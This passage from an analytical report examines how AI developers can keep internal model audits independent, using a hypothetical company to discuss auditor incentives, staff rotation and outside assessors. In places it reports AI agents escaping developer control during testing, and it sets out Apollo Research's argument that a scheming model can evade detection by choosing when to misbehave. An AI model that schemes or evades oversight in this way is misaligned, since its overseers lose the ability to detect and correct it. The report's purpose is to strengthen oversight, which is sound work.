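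The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and it may have evidence it can't publish. But the three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, which makes the company's account hard to test.

An auditor who believes that Korbak lost his job for talking to METR has a reason to be cautious, even if the belief is mistaken. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. He is an interested party, and nobody has published an independent survey of OpenAI's staff. The three also feared that the company would use their dismissals as a reason to withdraw from outside assessment. In November, OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors, which is evidence against that.

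### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak to contain the models.

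According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about every incident it knew of.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI developer has identified. Quoted in the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he described an "extensive and transparent effort" since July to deal with the problem and said OpenAI would keep engaging constructively with Bonta's office.

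No court has tested these allegations yet. Even if they are true, they would not necessarily show that an audit was slanted, because a company can also put speed ahead of safety by ignoring an accurate audit. If the case brings out internal messages about launch dates and test results, it could still provide better evidence about incentives than anything now public. Such messages would be more likely to reveal deliberate pressure than unconscious bias.

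### Whether shared equity makes auditors more careful

One objection is that auditors who own shares also lose money if a model causes a disaster, so the lead auditor's $2 million of stock might make her stricter.

Suppose a release will raise the value of her shares by 5% if nothing goes wrong, and a disaster would make them worthless. On average, she makes money from the release if the chance of disaster is below about 4.8%. Now suppose Larkfield is worth $50 billion, and a disaster would do another $500 billion of damage to other people. If their losses are included, the release is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about 0.5%. (Benefits to customers would raise that figure.) Between 0.5% and 4.8%, she can expect to profit from approving a release that does more harm than good on average.

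The gap grows if she can sell early. If nine in ten such disasters would become known only after she had sold, she would gain from approving the release at any risk below about 48%.

Accounting firms similarly argue in their defence that lawsuits and damage to their reputation give them a strong reason to report problems. Moore and colleagues accept this, but doubt that a distant and uncertain penalty can outweigh an immediate reward. They add that an individual auditor's interests can differ from the firm's. People also tend to risk a larger loss later to avoid a certain loss now.

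The objection is strongest for faults that customers would notice within weeks, because those could lower the share price before anyone sold their shares, and much weaker for a hidden fault that might do nothing for two years.

### Paying auditors for accuracy

Larkfield could pay its auditors only in cash, with no launch bonus. To compete for skilled people, it could offer them the cash value of the equity that a trainer at the same level receives. It would probably still lose some candidates who hope its shares will grow tenfold. Cash pay would reduce the auditors' conflict of interest but not remove it, because they would still depend on Larkfield for their jobs.

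A bonus for each fault found would create the opposite bias by rewarding auditors for exaggerating. The Gujarat trial suggests rewarding accuracy instead. Larkfield's board could base a bonus on how well the auditors tell copies of a model with planted faults from clean ones. But the auditors would have no reason to slant a verdict on a test copy, so this test would not show whether they slant verdicts in real audits. The board would also need someone to recheck a random part of each audit.

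Paying auditors in cash doesn't address loyalty or the wish to defend an earlier verdict, but Larkfield could address these by changing how its auditors reach a judgement. Moore and colleagues cite evidence that people indulge a bias more readily when approving someone else's proposal than when making their own. The auditors should therefore write down their own estimate of the risk before reading the training team's. Laboratory research also suggests that people think more self-critically when they must justify themselves to a respected expert whose views they can't guess. Larkfield could appoint an outside reviewer and withhold the reviewer's opinion from the auditors until they have submitted their own.

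### Protecting the audit budget

A computing quota needs an exact definition. Suppose Larkfield promises the audit team a fixed amount of computing power, equal to 4% of what the company has today. If the company's capacity doubles every year, that amount will be 1% of the total in two years. Larkfield could also fill the quota with old chips that run the newest model slowly, or with time that it can always postpone. It could instead promise a set number of hours each month on the same kind of chips that will run the released model, and have the audit team report monthly to the board how many hours it received.

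The budget should include time as well. If Larkfield guarantees ten working days for an audit, those days should start when the training team hands over the final model. Otherwise a training team that runs a week late can use up half the audit time.

### Dismissals and protected channels

Larkfield could require its board's approval before anyone dismisses an auditor. In a dispute like OpenAI's, executives would have to put their reasons in writing, and the employee could answer them before losing the job. Directors could also examine evidence that is too confidential to publish. But the board would often rely on an investigation the executives had commissioned, so it should be able to appoint its own investigator.

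The rule would also need to cover demotions and transfers, or executives could remove an inconvenient auditor by giving her another job. It should still allow dismissal for serious misconduct. An auditor who leaks model weights must be dismissed, and the board may need to suspend her access the same day while it examines the case.

Protected reporting channels work best against deliberate pressure. An auditor whose manager orders her to change a figure can report the order, but one who is unconsciously biased towards a favourable verdict doesn't know there is anything to report. A channel also doesn't oblige anyone to act on a report. Arthur Andersen had an internal group to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron. Moore and colleagues argue that such groups need legal protection.

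Auditors also need to know in advance what they may tell outsiders. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations. Larkfield could list the material that its auditors may share with an approved assessor without asking, name someone who must answer other requests within a day, and provide a messaging system that keeps a record. The record would help the company trace a leak and help an auditor show that she had followed the rules.

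## Staff moving between training and audit

Rules on pay and dismissal protect an auditor while she works on the audit team, but they don't address the problems that arise when staff change teams. An auditor who joins the training team takes her knowledge of the tests with her. Someone from the training team who becomes an auditor may have to judge a model she helped to build. An auditor who hopes to join the training team may also audit its work too leniently.

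### When an auditor joins the training team

Suppose a quarter of Larkfield's 20 auditors move to training each year, so ten have moved after two years. These former auditors can weaken an audit without taking a file or breaking a promise. One who spent a year writing scenarios about locked documents will probably think of locked documents when she needs a training task, and the audit may then resemble the tasks the model was trained on.

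A cooling-off period makes an auditor wait before she joins a training team. For six months after losing access to the audit files, she might work on billing software, where she can't influence training. How much this protects the audit depends on how long its tests stay in use.

Suppose Larkfield runs six tests at a time, uses each for 18 months, and replaces one every three months. If an auditor leaves on the day the newest test starts, the oldest has three months left. When she joins the training team six months later, two of the six have retired, four are still in use, and the newest will be used for another year. If auditors leave at a steady rate, seven or eight will have joined the training team by the end of the second year, and four or five of them will know a test that is still in use.

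The wait therefore has to last at least until every test the mover has seen has been retired. At Larkfield that is 18 months, or more if she helped draft a test that hasn't started yet. At the pace that Gomez and colleagues cite, developers would release about five major models in that time. An engineer's skills could go out of date during such a wait, and she might resign and join a competitor rather than wait.

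Larkfield could keep the six-month wait if the five auditors who move to the training team each year all left audit on the same day. Suppose they leave on January 1, and the remaining auditors introduce new tests that month. The next group leaves a year later and joins the training team in July, so the tests can be used for 18 months before any former auditor who knows them starts work there. This only works if the departing auditors don't help write the new tests.

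Auditors can keep using the methods behind a test after they retire it. A former auditor may know which AI model judges the transcripts and what sort of lie it tends to miss, and that knowledge could stay useful for years. Larkfield could keep her from working on graders and data that target the faults she used to test for. But it would lose some of her help, since someone who has read hundreds of invented summaries is well placed to spot a grader that rewards them.

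### When a trainer joins the audit team

If trainers fill the five vacancies each year, up to half of the audit team could be former trainers after two years. The main danger is what accountants call self-review, where auditors assess their own earlier work. ACCA's *Internal audit*, a guide from a professional body for accountants, warns that people who move into internal audit from operational jobs may face it. If an engineer writes a grader in the spring and audits it in the autumn, she is likely to reject the same objections she considered and rejected when she wrote it.

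The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) presume that an auditor's objectivity is impaired if she gives assurance on an activity she was responsible for in the previous 12 months. *The internal audit function in banks* (2012), guidance from the international Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, calls for a written policy on staff moves and an appropriate cooling-off period before someone audits the area she came from, but doesn't specify how long the period should be.

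A grader can stay in use for longer than 12 months, so Larkfield should base the restriction on what a former trainer worked on as well as how long ago she left training. She would not judge any model trained with her graders or data, however long ago she wrote them. The company would need a record of who wrote each grader and dataset to enforce this.

It would also have to decide how widely to apply the rule. If each year's five newcomers can't take part in any verdict for 12 months, only 15 auditors can. A narrower rule would let someone who wrote graders for spreadsheet tasks audit the model's knowledge of biology. Under either rule, she could explain her graders to the other auditors, as long as someone else decided whether they were sound.

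Neither the standards nor the Basel guidance sets a fixed waiting period for an auditor who moves to the team she audited. In most companies, she could misuse her knowledge of the checks only on purpose, but at an AI developer she can also spoil a test by accident. Corporate rules adopted unchanged would not solve that problem.

### Auditing future colleagues

Most of the research on rotation concerns companies that use internal audit as a "management training ground". These companies hire people into internal audit for a short stay, or move existing staff through it, and then promote them into management. *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function as a Management Training Ground* (Messier, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011) reports that over half of companies with an internal audit function do this.

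The clearest evidence that an expected future job can affect an auditor's judgement comes from an experiment with 74 internal auditors, which Rose, Rose and Norman (2013) describe in *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised...?* Those who expected to move into senior management were more likely to side with managers who wanted to record revenue aggressively.

The experiment also tested giving the board more control over these promotions as a remedy. This made the auditors even less objective, possibly because they expected directors to want good news too. Larkfield's board committee therefore can't assume that taking over promotions will make auditors more candid, at least when the promotion is into the team they audit.

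In a later experiment, reported in *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*, Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018) gave 79 experienced auditors from the gaming industry a case about a large investment on which management and the audit committee wanted different outcomes. Auditors who reported to management assessed the risks in the way management preferred when internal audit was a training ground for management. When it wasn't, risk assessments didn't differ significantly by reporting line.

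For Larkfield, this suggests that a reporting line to the board matters most if auditors expect to join the training team. But in the same experiment, auditors' overall recommendations were more favourable to the investment when they reported to the audit committee, which the researchers hadn't expected. In Norman and colleagues' earlier fraud experiment, auditors also softened what they told a committee.

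Chacko's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships on Internal Auditors' Judgments*, surveyed experienced auditors in the United States and India. Career auditors and those passing through on the way to management gave similar assessments of fraud and control risks, whether they reported to the audit committee's chair or to the chief financial officer. There may be no effect, or the study may have been unable to detect one. It may also matter that Rose and colleagues' auditors had to resist something managers openly wanted, which is closer to the position of an auditor whose finding would delay a launch.

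### Results at companies that rotate auditors

For *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality*, Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015) interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two audit committee chairs about how rotation might affect a company's accounts, then tested those ideas on company data. Companies that rotated their internal auditors had significantly lower financial reporting quality than companies that didn't.

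"Significantly" here means statistically significant, not necessarily large. The companies also chose whether to rotate, so those that did may have differed in other ways. Rotation can harm an audit either because auditors want a job in management or because they leave before they become good at auditing. Larkfield would need a different remedy for each, since a longer wait between jobs wouldn't fix inexperience.

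Christ and colleagues found that consistent leadership or supervision of the audit function could reduce the harm. Larkfield could provide this by making its lead auditor and her deputies permanent while more junior staff move. Oversight by the audit committee also helped, as did oversight and direction by management. But Larkfield should be wary of relying on management's direction, because the firewall exists partly to stop managers from steering an audit.

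Messier and colleagues found that outside auditors charge higher fees to companies that use internal audit as a training ground. In an experiment, outside auditors saw the internal auditors at such companies as less objective but no less competent. These findings concern reputation, which might be undeserved. Still, they suggest that rotation could lead outsiders to doubt the objectivity of Larkfield's auditors and give their work less weight, even if the auditors were perfectly honest.

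If the head of audit also rotates, the board can watch for bias in what she chooses to examine. FM Magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* lists safeguards from the Institute of Internal Auditors for this situation. The audit committee should help select and evaluate the head of audit, and look closely at how she covers the area she came from and expects to return to. Where possible, she should report to someone outside that area. For example, if Larkfield's lead auditor came from the group that trains the model to write code, the committee could ask why only ten of her 500 scenarios involve code.

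### Why an audit team might need former trainers

The best argument for letting staff move between training and audit is that auditors have to understand training to find its faults, and few people understand both frontier training and audit. An auditor who can't expect a job on the training team may be more independent, but she is of little use if she can't recognize a bad grader.

Internal audit also seems to improve financial reporting only when it is both competent and independent. Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016) found support for this in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, which surveyed 189 chief internal auditors at large American companies about the 2009 financial year. They measured competence by the average hourly rate in the audit budget, and independence partly by the audit committee's influence over internal audit relative to management's. They compared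 these measures with signs of poor financial reporting, such as unusual accounting adjustments.

Hourly cost is a rough measure of skill, and a survey at one point in time can't establish cause. But the study's measure of independence is more informative than an organization chart. Abbott and colleagues note that in earlier research, 96% of chief internal auditors agreed that they reported to the audit committee. Because nearly every company has this formal reporting line, it can't explain why some audits are better than others.

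The reasoning behind the study is that an auditor must first detect a problem and then be willing to report it:

chance that a fault reaches the board = chance that the auditor detects it × chance that she reports it accurately

Suppose Larkfield's career auditors detect 40% of serious faults and accurately report 95% of those, so 38% of all serious faults reach the board. Former trainers who hope to return to training detect 70% but accurately report only 70% of those, so 49% reach the board. The former trainers get more faults to the board even though they are less independent. They would do worse than the career auditors if they accurately reported less than about 54% of what they found, or if leaked tests cut their detection rate to 50%, since only 35% of faults would then reach the board.

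These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones for an AI developer. They still show that Larkfield can't choose between the two teams based on independence alone.

Rotation can also make an audit team less competent, because people leave just as they have learned to audit. *Internal Audit Competency and Financial Reporting Quality* uses LinkedIn data on audit staff and finds that companies with more experienced and better educated audit teams tend to have fewer misstatements and fewer material weaknesses in their controls. If a quarter of Larkfield's auditors leave each year, their replacements bring recent knowledge of training, but the team keeps losing people who know how a model can produce misleading test results.

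Some kinds of audit also need former trainers more than others. Gomez and colleagues think that audits of models require scarce AI safety specialists. But ordinary IT and security auditors can use most of their existing skills to check access controls and incident response, and governance audits need few specialized technical tools. Larkfield's three internal auditors mostly check whether the company follows its own rules, so they could come from outside the AI industry and never work in training. The argument for rotation applies mainly to the 20 people who test models.

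### What AI developers have published

No AI developer appears to have published a policy on staff moving between training and audit teams, or a cooling-off period for moves in either direction. A company may have private rules, but outsiders cannot assess them.

Individual moves occasionally become public, as when OpenAI transferred Aleksander Madry from leading its evaluations of catastrophic risk to working on AI reasoning. Public accounts don't establish whether he had to wait before starting the new role, or whether the company replaced any tests he knew. At Anthropic, where the Alignment team both develops training environments and tests models, someone might switch between the two kinds of work without changing departments, and a policy that covered only formal transfers would not apply.

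### Three ways to staff the audit team

Larkfield could make audit a permanent career, let people move from training to audit but not back, or allow moves in both directions and retire the tests those people have seen.

| Arrangement | Secrecy of the tests | Knowledge of training | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent audit careers | Strong | Goes out of date | Loyalty to people the auditors have worked with for years |
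| Moves from training to audit only | Strong | Recent when each person arrives | Newcomers defend their own earlier work |
| Rotation with test retirement | Depends on retiring tests on time; methods can still leak | Recent | Auditors defend earlier work and protect their next job |

Allowing staff to move only from training to audit is probably the best choice for most of Larkfield's audit team. These moves bring in recent knowledge of training without taking knowledge of the tests back to the training teams, and a record of who wrote each grader can limit how much auditors review their own work. Recruitment is difficult, though, because a good engineer may not accept a job that closes off most of the company's senior posts. Larkfield would need to create senior technical posts in audit that she could reach without managing people. It also couldn't stop her from resigning to train models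 for a competitor. Her knowledge of Larkfield's tests would then do little direct harm to its audits, but the hope of such a job could still affect her judgement while she worked as an auditor.

If too few trainers accept those terms, rotating staff and retiring tests may be better than having an audit team that doesn't understand the training. Larkfield would then need a permanent lead auditor, a fixed date for moves and enough people to write new tests every year. If it can't write them that quickly, it should lengthen the wait.

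## Outside checks on internal auditors

However Larkfield staffs its audit team, everyone on it works for Larkfield. A customer or regulator who reads that the company has a firewall can't tell whether it works. An outside assessor could find out if Larkfield gives it enough access.

### What an outsider can check

An outside assessor's most direct job is to test the firewall. The assessor could plant the decoy scenario about a shipping company and compare the log of who opened the audit files with the list of auditors. It could also ask ten randomly chosen trainers what they know about the last audit. If four of them can describe its scenarios, the firewall has failed, even if the log shows that only auditors opened the files.

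An assessor can also repeat part of an audit. Suppose Larkfield's auditors scored 1,000 transcripts, and someone changed 20 of the verdicts from "lie" to "honest". An assessor who rescores 150 transcripts at random has about a 96% chance of drawing at least one altered verdict. If someone changed only five, the chance is about 56%. These figures hold only if the assessor draws the sample, because a company that picks the 150 transcripts can leave out the altered ones.

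The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments from robustness assessments. A confirmatory assessment examines how a developer did its own assessment and whether the conclusions are well supported, while a robustness assessment applies independent methods. Rescoring transcripts is confirmatory and can't reveal a fault that none of Larkfield's scenarios brings out, so the assessor should also write some scenarios of its own.

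An outside assessor can tell the public whether it is getting the same information as the board. In the earlier example, Larkfield's auditors doubted that a model met the 5% limit, but the chief executive told the board that it had passed. An assessor who had read the auditors' report, the board paper and the system card could state that these documents conflicted without revealing any prompts.

Outsiders can also judge how much a broken rule matters. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance with its scaling policy and disclosed several lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which may well be right, but it was assessing the seriousness of its own breach.

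### In-house, shared and outsourced audit

A company can bring outsiders into internal audit itself. Gomez and colleagues compare three arrangements: an in-house team, a co-sourced function in which employees and outside specialists share the work, and a fully outsourced one. The table shows the risk level they assign to each, so "low" is good.

| Arrangement | Risk to independence | Risk of missing expertise | Risk to information security |
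|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium: outsiders may not trust it | Medium: developers have technical experts but may lack audit experience | Low: auditors work inside existing security |
| Co-sourced | Low: outside experts take part in the most important audits | Low: combines inside knowledge with outside specialists | Medium: depends on well-designed contracts and access rules |
| Outsourced | Low, unless commercial conflicts undermine it | Medium: knows auditing well but the company poorly | High: sensitive material must leave the company, or the audit sees less |

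An in-house team can follow a repair for months and learn how people really work, while an outside provider can start sooner and compare the company with others it has audited. A company can change its arrangement over time. Gomez and colleagues cite Monzo, a British bank that outsourced its internal audit entirely in 2018, later shared the work with an outside provider, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

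One proposal favours an internal head of audit who can call in specialists. Larkfield's three internal auditors might hire an outside firm to check how the audit team estimated its detection rate, while only Larkfield's employees handle the weights. The main danger is confusion over who does what. The internal auditors and the firm might each assume the other is checking the graders, so that nobody checks them.

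The "low" rating for an outsourced auditor's independence seems generous where executives choose the auditor. In Gujarat, outside pollution auditors still reported false readings when the plants hired and paid them. Gomez and colleagues themselves note the conflict of interest when an audit provider also sells the company consulting or software. Larkfield's board should therefore choose the firm and bar it from selling anything else to the people it audits.

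### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In 2025, Anthropic analysed the risk that its models would sabotage its work or its safety efforts, and asked METR to review the analysis. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the argument.

METR could examine Anthropic's reasoning more closely than the facts behind it. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR's review relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions, and METR did not directly inspect most of the underlying sensitive evidence. In this kind of review, the assessor lists what would have to be true for the company's argument to hold, and the company confirms or corrects each item. This protects secrets and can help the assessor find gaps in the argument, but the company's answers are limited by what it knows.

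The chain-of-thought error shows why outside reviewers should be able to check their assumptions directly. Suppose a reviewer had written, "We assume that no grader saw the model's reasoning during training." Before Anthropic found the error, its staff would probably have confirmed this in good faith. A reviewer who could sample the graders' input would have had a good chance of discovering that the assumption was false.

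METR later got more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed whole companies rather than single models, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, but each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

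Outside investigators can be short of time as well as access. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit had six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Such a review can share a weakness with the internal audit it is checking, since both depend on AI models to read the transcripts.

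Anthropic's current scaling policy provides for outside review of its Risk Reports when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it. The Trust must approve the reviewers, but Anthropic selects the candidates. An internal auditor who wants an outside review has to persuade the trustees to request one.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Such evaluators are called embedded assessors. OpenAI announced its first agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

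| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI approves which employees it may interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
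| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

A pilot at OpenAI by Transluce, a non-profit research lab, comes closest to an outside check on an internal audit team. Transluce's staff were due to start in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes their access to selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. With these, an assessor could compare a model's behavior with the evaluation's recorded results. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

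Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee's directors will have an account of the audit that OpenAI's executives didn't write. The public will get a shorter version. OpenAI can request redactions, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

A second assessment, planned for early 2027, would run for about eight weeks. Transluce would also see how evaluation results inform decisions to release a model, according to OpenAI's post, as quoted by thezvi. That would come closer to testing whether unwelcome findings are passed up the reporting line.

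Of the engagements with a stated length, Apollo Research's is the longest. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team can query intermediate checkpoints and read code, datasets and reinforcement learning records, including rewards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch article. OpenAI can withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to do so just because the material is unfavourable.

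METR's first assessment covers a single training run, though METR sets its own priorities within that scope. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. A second assessment, of the monitors for OpenAI's models, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on what it should cover.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI find and fix faults during training and will publish some findings. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. If Goodfire advises the training team on how to remove a fault, it shouldn't be the one to confirm that the fault is gone, for the same reason that Larkfield's auditors shouldn't audit rewards they helped design.

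### Interviews and the promise of employee-like access

Outside assessors, like internal auditors, need interviews to learn what the documents leave out. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI selects them. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches them. This rule would give an engineer who wanted to report her manager a reason to keep quiet.

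Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a grader had never been reviewed. Apollo could settle the matter by checking the review records, if it has access to them. If it doesn't, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something.

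Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly walking back. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

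OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for the claims under review.

The critics are right that this isn't what Altman promised. The lack of common standards explains why the terms differ between assessors, but OpenAI could have let assessors read its Slack without an industry standard. The agreements could still produce good evidence on the questions they cover. An assessor with access to checkpoints, rewards and training data can test a claim about training more thoroughly than METR could test Anthropic's claims in 2025.

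A larger gap is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Even if Transluce concluded that the alignment evaluations were excellent, OpenAI could still release a model that had failed them.

Anthropic's programme will face the same test. Anthropic made its pledge first, but promising employee-like access does not settle whether assessors can choose whom they interview, read internal messages, examine the release decision and publish without the company's approval. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even assessors with good access may achieve little if their findings don't affect the company's decisions.

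### Assessing a training run from outside

Most outside testing has been done on finished or nearly finished models. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should also examine how the model was trained. It focuses mainly on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

Apollo argues that a scheming model can escape detection at the end of training if it is good enough at choosing when to misbehave that its developer sees nothing bad, and if its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to work out what it would do in other circumstances. An earlier checkpoint may be clumsier or easier to read, so a bad tendency might be visible halfway through training but not later. Apollo is very uncertain about this and says that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge outside an experiment, which makes it hard to know what to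 test for.

It proposes three kinds of assessment, which need different access:

- **Checkpoint evaluations.** The assessor tests copies of the model from different points in training. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and return the results, but an assessor who can query the checkpoints directly can follow up on surprises.
- **Data inspections.** The assessor reads the training examples, the tasks and graders, and records of the model's attempts. This can reveal whether training actually rewarded a bad habit, which a test of a checkpoint can't establish.
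- **Process reviews.** The developer records each change it made to the training run and what prompted it, and the assessor reads the record.

Process reviews are the outside check most relevant to the firewall. Suppose Larkfield's trainers notice alarming reasoning 12 times during a run, and each time add data that makes the reasoning look better. If each change independently has a 10% chance of hiding the problem instead of fixing it, there is about a 72% chance that at least one does. Nobody has broken a rule or seen an audit prompt, but the trainers have come close to training against the reasoning that the auditors rely on. Each change might look sensible on its own, so only someone who reads the whole record would see this.

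Larkfield's own auditors could read that record, so the case for an outsider needs other reasons. Apollo argues that developers mostly examine training to fix faults that make a product worse, and that their alignment staff are too rushed to look for a hidden problem that doesn't affect sales. It also argues that a developer's own finding lacks credibility because the supporting evidence is secret. An outsider can read the evidence and publish only the conclusion.

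Access is the main obstacle to outside checks. Apollo separates information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from ideas that fit in a few sentences, such as a new training method. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them, but it has to rely on a confidentiality agreement to protect ideas, because assessors will remember them. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

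Apollo expects that these assessments won't delay releases, because they can run alongside training. That seems right for gathering evidence. But if an assessor finds something serious a week before launch, the company will still have to choose between delaying the release and going ahead anyway.

### Outsiders' own incentives

Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has a stake in the argument. Assessors in general depend on developers for access, and often for money and future work.

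Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI supplies the computing power. The lack of payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Transluce still hopes to do the broader assessment in 2027, and OpenAI will decide whether it happens. An assessor in that position might soften a finding without noticing, as might an internal auditor who hopes for a job on the training team. Goodfire has a different tie to OpenAI. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, and Goodfire reportedly declined.

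OpenAI's protocols for the assessments cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These provisions can address the conflict of interest when an assessor wants a job at OpenAI, but they do less when an organization needs OpenAI to invite it back.

It would help more if someone other than the developer paid the auditors. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a non-profit that advocates independent audits. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he suggests that insurers and large customers could demand audits before they do business with a developer. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster wants an accurate audit more than a flattering one, at least for the losses its policy covers. It has less reason to care about harm to people who could never make a claim. AVERI's funders include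 an AI insurance company and employees of leading AI developers, so it isn't free of financial interests either.

Larkfield could reduce the problem by signing a three-year agreement that its executives can't cancel in response to a finding. Its board could choose the assessor and fix the fee in advance. Another assessor could later repeat a randomly chosen part of the work, as the researchers arranged in Gujarat.

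### What the United States requires

Developers can't withdraw from a law as they can from a pilot. The state laws so far require disclosure or an outside check, and leave the separation of teams to the company.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how they govern the work internally. The act also requires an anonymous channel for staff to report dangers, but it doesn't require an outside audit or a firewall. Larkfield could comply while its testers reported to the head of research, as long as it described its practices truthfully.

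New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports, and doesn't require separate training and audit teams.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. Its effect on the firewall will depend on what the auditors examine. If they check only whether Larkfield ran the tests it promised, they could approve the company even if its trainers had seen every test question. If they also check who had access to the tests and who could edit the results, Larkfield would have a strong reason to separate the teams before the audit.

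The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 comes closest to providing for separation inside the company, because a board committee is to oversee the reports of both an internal team and an external auditor. But like the European Union's code of practice, the accord allows the internal team to report to the executives whose controls it checks. OpenAI says its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
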